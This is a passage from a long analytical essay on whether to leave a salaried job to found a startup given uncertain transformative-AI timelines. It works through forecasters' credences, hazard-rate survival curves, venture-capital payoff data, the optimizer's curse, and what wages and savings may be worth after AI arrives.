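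Kokotajlo's timelines have since become much shorter, as the table shows. Ord's example is therefore out of date, but his argument still holds. Although Kokotajlo and Erdil had access to much the same public evidence in November, their credences differed by at least 30 percentage points. According to Patel, they disagreed mainly about whether better AIs could keep accelerating AI research with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that they could. Someone who trusts the two equally should put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at 35% or more, and also take seriously Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation.

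### From a credence to a survival curve

A venture takes time to pay, so a person also needs to know how the probability is spread over the five years. A survival curve gives the chance that transformative AI has still not arrived after a given time. The simplest version assumes a constant hazard rate, h, which means that the chance of arrival in the next month is the same in every month that begins without it. The chance of no arrival by year t is then

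S(t) = e^(−ht).

If the chance of arrival within five years is 50%, then S(5) = 0.5 and h = ln 2 / 5 = 0.139, or about 14% a year. The chance of arrival during one full year is slightly lower, at 13%, because the rate applies to a shrinking probability that AI hasn't arrived yet. If a founder sells a company after 49 months, the chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived by then is e^(−0.139 × 49/12), or 57%.

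| Credence in arrival within five years | Hazard rate per year | No arrival by month 24 | No arrival by month 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5% | 91% | 83% |
| 30% | 7.1% | 87% | 75% |
| 50% | 14% | 76% | 57% |
| 70% | 24% | 62% | 37% |

The hazard rate may not be constant. It would rise if AI were speeding up its own development, and there is some evidence that it is. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a METR study that found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Greenblatt's estimates also imply a rising rate. With a constant hazard rate, a 50% chance within five years would mean a 29% chance within 2.5 years, but Greenblatt gives 25%. That leaves a 33% chance in the second half if nothing happens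 in the first.

The rate could also fall. If AI companies spend another five years and vast sums without building transformative AI, that would be evidence that the current approach doesn't lead to it. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two views, one with a 30% chance of arrival every year and the other with a 2% chance. Their chance for the first year is 16%. If five years pass with no arrival, the faster view becomes much less credible, and their chance for the sixth year is only 6%. In Kokotajlo's earlier distribution, the chance also fell in later years. It was 49% for the next presidential term if AI hadn't arrived in the current one, and 35% for the term after that if it still hadn't arrived.

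### How soon the venture has to pay

The base case assumes that a successful venture always pays in the short world. If transformative AI arrives in year one, though, the founder may have nothing to sell yet. Let a be the share of short worlds in which the venture has enough time to pay. The chance of winning the short-world prize falls from 10% to 10% × a, and the founder otherwise gets the fallback, so

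D(short) = 0.1a × 39 − 2 = 3.9a − 2.

The venture beats the job in the short world only if a is above 51%. The break-even credence rises as a falls. It is 30% in the base case, 35% when a is 90%, 46% when a is 75%, and 70% when a is 60%. For example, when a is 75%, D(short) is 0.925, so the break-even credence is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.925), or 46%.

With a constant hazard rate and a 50% chance of arrival within five years, transformative AI arrives after month 49 in 14% of short worlds. For a founder who won't be paid until month 49, D(short) is therefore about −1.5. D(long) is also negative, at −0.8, so no credence in a short world would justify leaving. For *a* to exceed 51%, the venture has to pay within about 24 months.

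| Hazard rate | Chance of arrival within five years | The venture must pay within |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from zero | 50% | 38 months |
| Constant | 50% | 24 months |
| Falls, as with the two equally credible views above | 46% | 18 months |

What counts as a payoff depends on the company. A founder who has a product, customers and shares by month 24 doesn't need to have found a buyer, because they may be able to hold the shares through the transition, but a founder who is still building a prototype has nothing for AI to make more valuable.

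A stronger belief in early AI can therefore become a reason to stay. For a venture that pays after exactly one year, with a constant hazard rate for AI's arrival, leaving is better by 0.05 years' pay at a 50% credence in a short world and by 0.19 at 90%. At 99%, it is worse by 0.47, because transformative AI would then have a 60% chance of arriving before the venture paid anything. Someone that confident would usually do better with something that pays within months, such as a salary.

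### A PhD and a book

The same reasoning applies to slow investments in doing good. In Lawsen's PhD calculation, a six-year delay left 45% of a career's value, so later work had to be 2.2 times as valuable to make up for it. A constant hazard rate with a 50% chance of arrival within five years gives similar figures of 44% and 2.3 times. With Ord's credence of about 20% instead of 50%, the delay leaves 77%, and later work has to be 1.3 times as valuable.

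These percentages are the chance that any working time remains after six years. They equal the share of a career's value that remains only if the hazard rate is constant and retirement is far off. Under those conditions, a person who reaches year six has the same prospects as someone starting today. If the rate falls over time, a person who reaches year six can expect a longer career from then on than someone starting today, so waiting loses a smaller share of the career's value.

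One reader objected that Lawsen's calculation treated work as equally valuable in every year before AGI. The field of AI safety was probably growing by more than 40% a year and, if timelines were short, might still be growing by 10 to 20% when the danger arrived. In a growing field, an early contributor can recruit and train people who then recruit others, so doing the same work a year sooner might make it 10 to 20% more valuable. Over six years, that compounds to a factor of 1.8 to 3. Multiplying this by Lawsen's original 2.2 means that a PhD would have to make later work roughly four to seven times as valuable. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so 100 people working for one year achieve far less than 10 people working for 10 years.

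Lawsen replied that some effects point the other way. Researchers who work shortly before AGI will have a much better idea of what it looks like, and experienced researchers may become more useful as more juniors who need direction join the field. A PhD also replaces the most junior years of a career, which are usually the least productive, rather than pushing every year back by six. If those years would have been half as valuable as later ones, the improvement needed falls from 2.3 times to about 1.6 times under the constant-hazard numbers. The growth argument is strongest for people who would spend the six years building up the field, and weaker for those who would spend them learning on the job what a PhD would have taught them.

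Ord uses the example of writing a book. He allows about five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and let it have an effect. With a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI in that time, the project keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He once thought there was no time for another book after *The Precipice*, but now believes he gave this argument too much weight.

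The 80% is a little too high, because a book's influence usually continues for years after publication. If the benefits came evenly between years five and fifteen, and the hazard rate stayed at 4.5%, the book would keep about 65% of its value. If transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving within five years, even a book whose whole benefit came in year five would keep only half its value. Writing it could still be the best choice, since a person's best option is often several times better than the next one. Ord guesses that when the best option would take five to ten years to produce its benefits, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

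### How far to defer to forecasters

Most people can't judge these forecasts on technical grounds, so they have to decide whom to trust. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

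This is a reason to take the companies' forecasts more seriously than many outsiders do. If Hassabis's two to three years also stretched by up to three times, AGI would arrive in two to nine years, and a five-year period would end near the middle of that range. But a rule that worked for predictions a few months ahead may not work for those several years ahead. Progress in AI capabilities over 18 months is also weak evidence of how quickly employers will reorganize around them.

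No one has a track record of predicting transformative AI, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as a basic weakness of the field. Predictions about related AI developments give some idea of the difficulty. Lee reports that the *State of AI Report* scored its previous ten predictions as two right, five partly right and three wrong. Its new list includes "AGI 2027" with no definition, so that prediction will be hard to score.

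Specialist forecasters have also changed their minds quickly. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for AI able to replace an AI company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, he gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought one would probably arrive in 2027. They estimated that AI had already sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that acceleration had been below 4% in their most aggressive model. Within three months, Patel went from expecting superintelligence in about a decade to expecting it by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

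These changes rest partly on the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues name METR's study of Anthropic as the biggest reason for their change, and Patel cites it too. If METR's estimate is too high, both are wrong in the same direction, so a person who treats them as independent evidence will become too confident. Greenblatt tries to limit a related problem, in which an opinion seems to gain support each time someone adopts it, by usually publishing numbers close to the view he holds before deferring to others. After deferring, his distribution is a bit wider and his median is later.

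One reasonable approach is to average the specialists' forecasts with a slower outside view. If the forecasts imply a 50% chance of a short world and the outside view implies 15%, giving the specialists 60% of the weight produces a 36% chance, and giving them 40% produces 29%. The base-case break-even credence of 30% falls between these results, and few people could say which weighting is right.

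### Deciding with a range of credences

Someone in this position may do better to give a range, such as 20% to 60%, than a single number. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence. To see whether the imprecision matters, a person can work out the decision at both ends of the range. If the venture has a 15% chance of success, they should leave throughout the range, and if it has a 5% chance, they should stay throughout it. In either case, they can decide without settling the argument between Kokotajlo and Erdil.

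If the payoffs in each world are fixed, checking the two ends of the range is enough, because the venture's advantage changes at a constant rate as the credence rises. If a higher credence also means the venture has less time to pay, some points in the middle need checking too. For example, the one-year venture above is worse than the job at 20%, better at 90% and worse again at 99%.

In the base case, leaving loses 0.26 years' pay at 20% and gains 0.82 at 60%. Someone who wants to limit their largest possible mistake should therefore leave, since wrongly staying could forgo more than wrongly leaving could lose. Another rule, maximin, chooses the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. It also favors leaving, because the venture's lowest is 6.62 years' pay and the job's is 5.8, both at 60%. But the results of both rules are sensitive to where the range ends. If it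 runs from 5% to 35%, leaving could lose 0.67 and could gain only 0.15, so the rule that limits mistakes favors the job. A person who uses a range still has to judge which probabilities to leave out.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that policymakers use forecasts to build scenarios instead of debating precise probabilities. This is harder for an employee, who has to either resign or stay, than for a government, which can often prepare for several scenarios at once. The paper's advice to set clear triggers for reassessment is easier to apply. One example is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, which would count against longer timelines. Two working weeks are 80 hours, about three times the longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured. At the current doubling time, models would reach 80 hours in about six months, at least on tasks with checkable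 answers and at a 50% success rate. Someone whose range of credences includes the break-even value could decide now how much to shift that range if models reach 80 hours by the summer of 2027, and how much if they don't.

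## The venture's chance of success and the size of its prize

The 10% chance of success in the running example needs at least as much scrutiny as the credence, since changing it by one percentage point matters about as much as changing the credence by seven. Some of the best evidence comes from companies backed by venture capital, money that investors put into young firms in return for shares. *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward, 2010) calculates what the founders of such companies in the United States received over about 20 years. The average founder received $5.8 million when the company went public, was sold or closed. Almost three-quarters received nothing, and a few received over a billion dollars.

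### What funded founders received

In a working paper with the same title, Hall and Woodward (2008) describe a sample of 20,961 companies, starting in 1987. Of these, 2,010 went public, 5,329 found buyers and 3,180 definitely ended with nothing for the founders. Hall and Woodward also counted 3,904 companies as worthless because more than five years had passed since their last funding. The remaining 6,538 had no outcome yet. Dropping them would have made founding look too attractive, because the big successes tended to come early while weak companies lingered. For each age, they therefore compared the number of exits with the number of companies old enough to have exited by then.

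Selling the company often wasn't a success for its founders. Investors usually have the right to get a set amount back before founders receive anything, so a sale at a low price can leave the founders with nothing. Reducing Suffering reproduces the 2010 paper's distribution, which is in 2006 dollars and treats all of a company's founders as a group.

| Founders' total payoff | Share of companies |
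|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9% |
| Up to $3 million | 6.3% |
| $3–12 million | 7.3% |
| $12–50 million | 7.0% |
| $50–100 million | 2.1% |
| $100 million–1 billion | 2.1% |
| Over $1 billion | 0.2% |

If every exit is valued at the bottom of its range, the average is $8 million per company, and 68% of that comes from the 2.3% of companies that paid their founders over $100 million. Fewer than one in six companies paid its founders $6 million or more, and the founders usually had to split that money.

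An investor who held 100 of these companies would have a 90% chance of owning at least one with a founders' payoff above $100 million, while a founder, who has only one company, has a 2.3% chance. The mean still belongs in an expected-value calculation, but it is a poor forecast of any one founder's payoff.

The median time from first venture funding to exit was a little over four years, and only 24% of companies, counting failures, had exited within two years. This is a problem for someone with a 50% credence in a short world and a constant hazard rate, who needs the venture to pay within about 24 months. More encouragingly, companies that exited in their second year produced more than a quarter of all the value in the 2008 data. But these times are measured from the first funding, which may come long after the founder has resigned.

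The study also provides a check on the example's assumption that failure costs two years' pay. Hall and Woodward assumed that a founder earned $150,000 a year at the startup and could earn $300,000 elsewhere. Brian Tomasik, who built the calculator on Reducing Suffering, puts the mean time to exit at about 4.5 years. A founder who works that long at half pay gives up a little over two years' pay at the outside salary. A founder whose company fails would probably lose more, because the failed companies took longer to exit.

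### The founders who never get funded

Everyone in Hall and Woodward's sample had already raised venture capital. Most people thinking of resigning haven't, and Tomasik's calculator tries to correct for this.

It starts with about $6 million per founder, Tomasik's estimate of the average payoff from shares alone. It then counts only 70% of any company payoff above $50 million, on the grounds that most people can tell they aren't the next Bill Gates. Finally, it adds the time needed to get funding. Tomasik assumes each attempt takes 1.5 years and has a 30% chance of success, so a founder who keeps trying will need five years on average. The table applies these corrections in turn, using the bottom of each payoff range to calculate the reduction for large payoffs.

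| Assumption added | Payoff | Years | Payoff per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding already secured | $6.0 million | 4.5 | $1.3 million |
| Modesty about talent | $4.5 million | 4.5 | $1.0 million |
| 30% chance of funding per attempt | $4.5 million | 9.5 | $480,000 |
| 10% chance instead of 30% | $4.5 million | 19.5 | $230,000 |

Tomasik acknowledges that the 30% and the 70% are guesses. The 1.5 years is hardly more reliable, since it rests on another writer's rough estimate and Tomasik's own limited experience at a startup that hadn't yet raised money. The calculator also treats attempts as independent, although someone investors have rejected three times is probably less likely than average to succeed on the fourth attempt. With the default inputs, which also allow for large donations doing less good per dollar, founding a company comes out slightly ahead of a salaried job per hour worked,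 but other plausible inputs reverse the result.

Few people would keep trying for 15 years. A more realistic plan is to try once, without pay, for 1.5 years and return to work if no investor is interested. Tomasik points out that the $5.8 million in the 2010 paper is the amount left after subtracting the salary from another job. The discount for talent reduces this to about $4.3 million, or 14.5 years' pay for someone who could earn $300,000. The attempt has a positive expected value if the chance of funding is above 1.5/14.5, or about 10%.

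Tomasik's 30% is well above that, while Ryan Carey's earlier estimate of 0.2% to 4% is well below it. Tomasik thought Carey's figure was too low because even Y Combinator, the most prestigious program for new startups, accepted 2.5% of applicants, and someone who could get a job at Google would probably have several times the usual chance. This argument is reasonable for that kind of applicant, but 30% may be too high for anyone else.

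In the running example, the long-world prize is 20 years' pay, which is $6 million at a salary of $300,000, or $12 million shared between two equal founders. About 11% of the companies in the study paid their founders that much, so a 10% chance of success is reasonable for someone who already has funding. Someone with a 30% chance of getting funding has only a 3.4% chance of success. For that person, keeping the job is better whatever they believe about AI, unless the short-world prize is above about 60 years' pay instead of the example's 40.

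But the successful companies in the study usually paid much more than the example's prize. Those that paid founders at least $12 million paid $67 million on average, even at the bottom of each range, which is about 110 years' pay per founder. With a long-world prize that large and a 3.4% chance of winning it,

D(long) = 0.034 × (110 − 8) − 2 = +1.5,

and the person should leave. The choice therefore depends on whether they value a small chance of enormous wealth in full, as they might if they planned to give most of it away.

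### Startups in 2025 and 2026

Figures for small businesses in general look much better, but they measure survival rather than the kind of success meant in the example. Van Dyke (2025), in *Small Business Failure Rates in 2024*, reports from official data that 79.6% of American businesses survive their first year and 50.6% five years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating* (2024) gives the ten-year figure in its title. A café still open after five years may pay its owner less than the old job did, and many venture-backed companies survive for a decade and then return nothing.

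Few new businesses raise venture capital. Americans filed nearly 5.5 million business applications in 2023, according to Axios' *Indiana startups survive longer than average* (2025). In the same year, 4,674 companies raised a first round of venture capital, according to PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook*. That is fewer than one company per thousand applications. Most applicants never wanted venture capital, so the ratio greatly understates the chances of those who seek it, but it shows how unusual Hall and Woodward's founders were.

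Founders who do raise money give up much of the company. Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026), based on the share records of startups that use Carta's software, finds that the median founding team owns 56% after the seed round, usually the first sizeable investment. It owns 36% after the next round, Series A, and 16.1% by Series C. Two founders splitting 16.1% equally would need to sell the company for about $75 million to receive $6 million each, and for more if investors have to be repaid first.

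The largest exits still dominate the total. Two companies, xAI and Wiz, made up 81.2% of the value of all exits in the first quarter, according to the *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (PitchBook and NVCA, 2026). The *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (PitchBook and NVCA, 2026) reports that AI companies received 82.7% of the money invested in the third quarter, while a shortage of exits continued to limit what investors got back. Fewer companies have gone public than a model of exit times predicted, according to the *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (PitchBook and NVCA, 2026). A founder who needs to go public to collect the prize will probably wait longer than the historical four years.

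### Cheaper building and more competitors

AI makes it cheaper to build a product, which should raise a founder's chance of success, but everyone else can build more cheaply too, and the added competition should lower that chance.

There is good evidence that more people are starting companies. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) found that after generative AI became widely available, startup formation rose 20% more in the industries whose tasks people most often gave to AI, and the new companies there were about 25% smaller. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that places in China with more AI expertise had a surge of new small firms after ChatGPT's release, while the number of new large firms fell.

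Solo founders started 36% of the new companies on Carta in 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) describes Nasdaq research that links the rise in one-person businesses to AI, but calls the one-person model largely untested. Walker and Shad (2025) found in *Solo Founders Report 2025* that solo founders led 30% of the startups founded in 2024 but received only 14.7% of the cash raised that year in rounds that set a share price.

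The evidence that AI helps startups succeed comes mainly from companies that already existed when ChatGPT was released. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021. After the release, startups where AI could do more of the staff's work cut jobs, wrote more code and became 21% more likely to receive venture capital. If the same gain applied to a new founder, a 30% chance of funding would become about 36%, and the 3.4% chance of winning the example's prize would become 4.1%, still below the 5.1% needed for the venture to match the job in a short world. These companies also had a head start on the people who entered the market because AI had made it easy. The venture firms most exposed to AI made 7% more first investments, but these were 12% smaller on average, so a new founder may find it easier to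 get a first investment but need another sooner.

Competition is easiest to see on Product Hunt, where people launch software products and users vote on them. Kim, Kang and Song (2026) studied 160,143 launches there in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*. The yearly number rose from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023, and had roughly doubled by 2025. Because the daily top 10 stayed the same size, the average product's chance of reaching it roughly halved. Solo founders' chances fell further, since they made most of the extra launches while teams' share of the top 10 rose from 50% to 53%. After ChatGPT's release, 97% of solo products had no update within a year, up from 95.1% before.

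A top-10 ranking doesn't measure income, and a growing market can support more successful products than a daily ranking has places for. Many of the launches were also quick experiments by people who hadn't left a job. A founder who works on one product for two years should do better than the average entrant. But the advantage is probably smaller than the low quality of the competition suggests, because the serious teams are using AI too.

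Nobody can yet tell which effect is larger for big exits. If the historical median time to exit still holds, half of the companies that first raised money just after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 haven't exited yet.

The two effects could roughly cancel out. Suppose competitors halve the chance of success from 10% to 5%, but cheaper building lets the founder find out in one year instead of two. Failure then costs one year's pay, so the fallback rises from 1 to 2 in the short world and from 8 to 9 in the long one. D(short) becomes +0.9 and D(long) becomes −0.45, so the break-even credence is 33%, slightly above the original 30%. The founder gets this benefit only by stopping after a year, because spending a second year improving a product that nobody wants would still cost two years' pay, with the lower chance of success.

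### Why founders expect too much

Hall and Woodward's payoff data imply that anyone in the 2008 sample with ordinary risk aversion and less than $0.7 million in savings would have been better off in a salaried job. They concluded that founders tended to be richer, more tolerant of risk, fonder of running a company or more optimistic about their products than typical workers. The data can't separate optimism from the other three explanations, but investors encourage it by paying founders a low salary and a large block of shares, which appeals most to people who believe in the product, whether or not they are right.

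Founders can be overconfident as a group even if people in general are not. Suppose that 1,000 people have ideas, each with a 3.4% chance of winning the example's prize. Their estimates of that chance are right on average, but the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. They all have a 50% credence in a short world, which makes leaving worthwhile if the chance of success is above 7.8%. About 100 will estimate a higher chance than that and leave. These founders will expect a 9.5% chance of success on average, but only three or four will succeed.

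### The optimizer's curse

The same thing happens when one person compares several ideas and picks the most promising. That idea may be better than the others, but the person is also likely to have overestimated its value. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows how much the best-looking option is overestimated when all the options are equally good and the errors are independent. The overestimate averages 0.85 standard deviations with three options and about two with 30. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, a founder who picks the best-looking of three ideas should expect the estimate to be about three points too high, or about seven points too high with 30 ideas. An estimated 10% chance of success would then mean about 7% with three ideas and 3% with 30. The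 overestimate is smaller when some ideas are much better than others, which Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in their correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* after fixing an error in their original simulation.

A reader of the post illustrated the problem with ten boxes of gold coins. One has a reliable label and contains 50 coins. The other nine contain 45 each, but their labels are unreliable, and the highest is 60. Someone who picks the highest label gets five fewer coins than the reliable box contains. A steady job is much like the reliable box, because the employee knows the salary quite well, while the value of each startup idea is mostly guesswork. If all the options were equally uncertain, correcting for the curse would usually lower the estimates without changing their order, but here it can change which option is best.

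The correction is to pull the estimate towards the base rate, meaning the success rate of similar ventures:

corrected q = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × base rate.

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and depends on how reliable the person's estimates are. If the true chances of similar ventures have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the estimates have errors of 3.5 points, then

w = 2² / (2² + 3.5²) = 4 / 16.25 ≈ 25%.

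This formula is exact only for normal distributions, but it is good enough for inputs this rough. Someone who corrects every idea this way before choosing doesn't need to deduct anything more for the number of ideas considered, if the base rate and the weight are about right.

The table applies it to the running example, with an estimate of 10%, a base rate of 3.4% and the original prizes.

| Weight on own estimate | Corrected chance of success | Break-even credence |
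|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 30% |
| 75% | 8.4% | 44% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 66% |
| 25% | 5% | None: stay |

At 5%, the person should stay at any credence, even though their own estimate said to leave at anything above 30%.

Another reader of the post objected that it isn't obvious which starting point to use for the correction. This is a difficulty here because the 3.4% depends on Tomasik's guess about funding. If the chance of funding is 10%, the base rate is only 1.1%, and even a person who gives their own estimate half the weight gets 5.6% and a break-even credence of about 88%. Founders can also defeat the purpose of the correction by choosing a flattering comparison group, since almost any founder can find a category in which most companies did well.

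Evidence that someone else has vetted the venture is a better reason to use a higher base rate. A founder with a signed funding offer can start from 11%, the share of funded companies that paid at least the example's prize, which lowers the break-even credence to 23%. Praise from friends shouldn't move the estimate much, since they would probably have praised the other ideas too.

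## What a salary and savings are worth if transformative AI arrives

Someone who has corrected their estimate of the venture's chances can still make the mistake of treating the job as a sure thing. Transformative AI would change the venture's prize, but it may also end the salary. In the running example, the job is worth three years' pay in the short world and ten in the long one, so a person with a 50% credence in a short world should expect 6.5 years' pay from staying. The three-year figure is based on a guess at how long the job would last and on level pay until it ends, though pay could easily rise first.

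### How automation can raise pay before it lowers it

When cash machines, which many people expected to replace tellers, spread through American banks in the 1990s, the number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13. But branches also became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the remaining tellers spent their time talking to customers instead of counting money. *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* (Todd, 2025) reports that total teller employment kept rising until 2008. Then online banking automated much more of the job, and employment fell.

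Radiologists may be at an earlier point on the same path. Their numbers have risen despite predictions that AI would replace them. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful*, a chapter from Todd's 2026 career guide, suggests this is because routine image analysis is a small part of the work. Radiologists also talk to patients, confer with other specialists and deal with unusual cases.

Pay depends on how much an extra hour of work adds. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* uses a standard formula for an occupation that produces reports (Y) from software (A) and analysts' hours (H):

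Y = [0.5A^ρ + 0.5H^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The number ρ measures how easily software can replace analysts. Ten units of each produce 10 reports. If AI then doubles the effective amount of software, output rises to 13.3 reports when ρ is −1 (each input needs the other) and to 14.8 when ρ is 0.8 (software can easily replace analysts).

Suppose a firm's output is Y = (0.5H^ρ + 0.5S^ρ)^(1/ρ), where H is analyst hours, S is the amount of software, and a higher ρ means software can more easily replace analysts. An extra analyst hour then adds 0.5 × (Y/H)^(1−ρ) to output. If H and S start equal and the amount of software doubles, the value of that extra hour rises by 78% when ρ is −1 but by only 8% when ρ is 0.8, even though output grows more in the second case. At ρ = 1, software and analysts are perfect substitutes, so no employer would pay an analyst more than the price of software that does the same work.

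Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. Investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which let AI do a growing share of tasks. Output rises, and some of it pays for more AI. 80,000 Hours describes a run of the model in which AI can do 10% of economically important tasks in 2026 and all of them by the early 2030s. Average wages rise about tenfold until around 2037, then crash to zero. They rise at first because the tasks that still need people limit total output. If people remain necessary for 1% of tasks, wages keep rising indefinitely, with everyone working on that 1%.

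A tenfold raise isn't something to plan on. The model can assume either that displaced workers move smoothly into the remaining tasks or that they leave the labor force for good, but an accountant who needs two years to retrain falls between those extremes. The model also has a single planner who chooses investment to benefit a representative consumer, so it can't show which employers would raise pay or which workers would get the raises.

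Even a much smaller rise in pay would make the job more attractive. Suppose that in the short world, pay stays at its current level in the first year, then rises to 1.5 times that level in the second year and twice that level in the third. The job is then worth 4.5. The fallback is worth 2, because a founder who fails returns to work in the third year, when pay is highest. D(short) falls from +1.9 to +1.3, and the break-even credence rises from 30% to 38%.

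Once AI can do everything, the case for falling wages is fairly simple. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* starts from a production function, Y = A × L^a × K^b, where A here is the level of technology, L is labor and K is capital. The wage is proportional to Y/L. If a + b is 0.9, because another input such as land is in fixed supply, output grows more slowly than labor and capital. The wage then falls by half if AI workers increase L a thousandfold and K grows just as much. Better technology could offset this fall. The essay also doesn't predict that people would starve, since they could have income other than wages.

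### Jobs and pay in 2026

By the middle of 2026, AI had helped some workers and hurt others, often within the same occupation. 80,000 Hours reports signs of less hiring of the most junior software engineers, while senior employment and average wages in the field had risen. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* discusses a study of American payrolls which found that employment fell by up to 13% among early- to mid-career workers in the occupations AI could most fully automate. Another study, of job postings and new hires in four countries, attributes the fall in entry-level jobs mainly to remote work, which makes juniors more expensive to train. The two explanations are hard to separate because the jobs people can do remotely are largely the ones AI can do (the correlation is 0.7).

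Pay depends on which tasks AI takes over, as well as how many. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) says that removing an occupation's simpler tasks leaves fewer, more expert workers on higher pay, while removing its hardest tasks opens the job to more people and lowers pay. Ride-sharing apps removed the hardest tasks from taxi driving, and 80,000 Hours says that they cut drivers' wages by about 20% and tripled the number of drivers. An early result for AI fits this account. In job postings from 39 countries, wages for jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks rose slightly over the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch.

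Two people with the same job title can therefore fare differently. Freund and Mann project that in office and administrative work, people who specialize in processing information will leave and earn less, while those better at dealing with customers and coordinating will stay and earn more. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, matched patents to job tasks and found that earlier labor-saving technology reduced the earnings of workers whose main tasks it could do.

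Layoffs can also be sudden. In February 2026, Jack Dorsey announced that the payments company Block would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000, saying that AI tools meant it needed fewer people (AI Frontiers, *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, 2026). A company may have other reasons for such a cut, and blaming AI may sound better to investors, but the employees lose their salaries either way.

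### Will the old job still be there?

The risk of layoffs strengthens the case for leaving less than it might seem, because the same layoffs would also damage the fallback. Suppose someone expects a 40% chance, in the short world, of losing the job after a year and finding no other. The job is then worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 years' pay. The fallback drops from 1 to 0.6, because in 40% of cases a failed founder would have no job to return to. D(short) rises to +2.34, and the break-even credence falls only from 30% to 25%.

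A hiring freeze has a larger effect in the other direction. If the employer keeps its staff but hires nobody new in the short world, the job is still worth 3 but the fallback is worth nothing. D(short) falls to +1.0, and the break-even credence rises to 44%. If the layoffs and the freeze happen together, the break-even credence is 31%, almost the same as in the base case. An employee who follows news of layoffs should therefore watch at least as closely whether their employer, and others like it, are still hiring at their level.

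This matters especially for junior staff, because the evidence of job losses is strongest for them. A senior engineer who leaves in 2026 could well find better-paid work in 2028. Someone two years into a career may find their old job gone, though they might have lost it even if they had stayed.

Skills can weaken too. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a study in which experienced endoscopists, after growing used to AI, found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4%. In another study, programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library became worse at reading and debugging code on their own. A founder who spends two years directing AI agents may return with weaker skills, but a colleague who stayed may lose skills too, since AI now writes about three-quarters of new code at Google. Only the difference between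 the founder's skills and the colleague's matters when comparing leaving with staying, and some founders will come back better at managing AI, which employers may want more.

### What a saved unit is worth

The short-world prize consists mostly of shares or cash that the founder still holds when transformative AI arrives. So far, the example has treated a unit of that wealth as worth the same as a unit of salary. Let m be the worth of a saved unit after arrival, compared with a unit spent before. If the person spends their salary before arrival, m applies only to the prize:

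D(short) = 0.1 × 40m + 0.9 × 1 − 3 = 4m − 2.1.

| m | D(short) | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.1 | None: stay |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | None: stay |
| 0.75 | +0.9 | 47% |
| 1 | +1.9 | 30% |
| 2 | +5.9 | 12% |
| 3 | +9.9 | 7% |

If m is below 0.525, the person should stay in the job no matter how likely they think a short world is. People who have thought hard about wealth after transformative AI disagree by far more than the difference between 0.5 and 3.

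Much of their disagreement concerns two quantities. One is R, the number of times over that a saved unit grows. The other is g, the person's spending after arrival, apart from the savings, as a multiple of their spending before. A simple formula combines them:

m = R × g^(−γ).

Here γ is relative risk aversion, which measures how fast extra money loses value as a person gets richer. Doubling someone's other spending halves the value of an extra dollar if γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. The formula still counts every unit of the prize equally.

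### Capital may replace wages

The argument for a high m is that people without wages will need some other claim on what the economy produces. In the past, income from capital couldn't far outgrow income from labor because production needed both. *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives the example of hammers, which lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them, while the hands gain value. When wealthy people saved, they added capital for workers to use, which raised wages. If robots can use the hammers, added capital will probably no longer have these effects.

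*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* reaches a similar result in a formal model. The shares of income going to labor and capital change little in the long run if AI remains a tool that needs human thought. But if AI can work without human thought, capital's share tends toward 100% and labor's toward zero, unless governments intervene.

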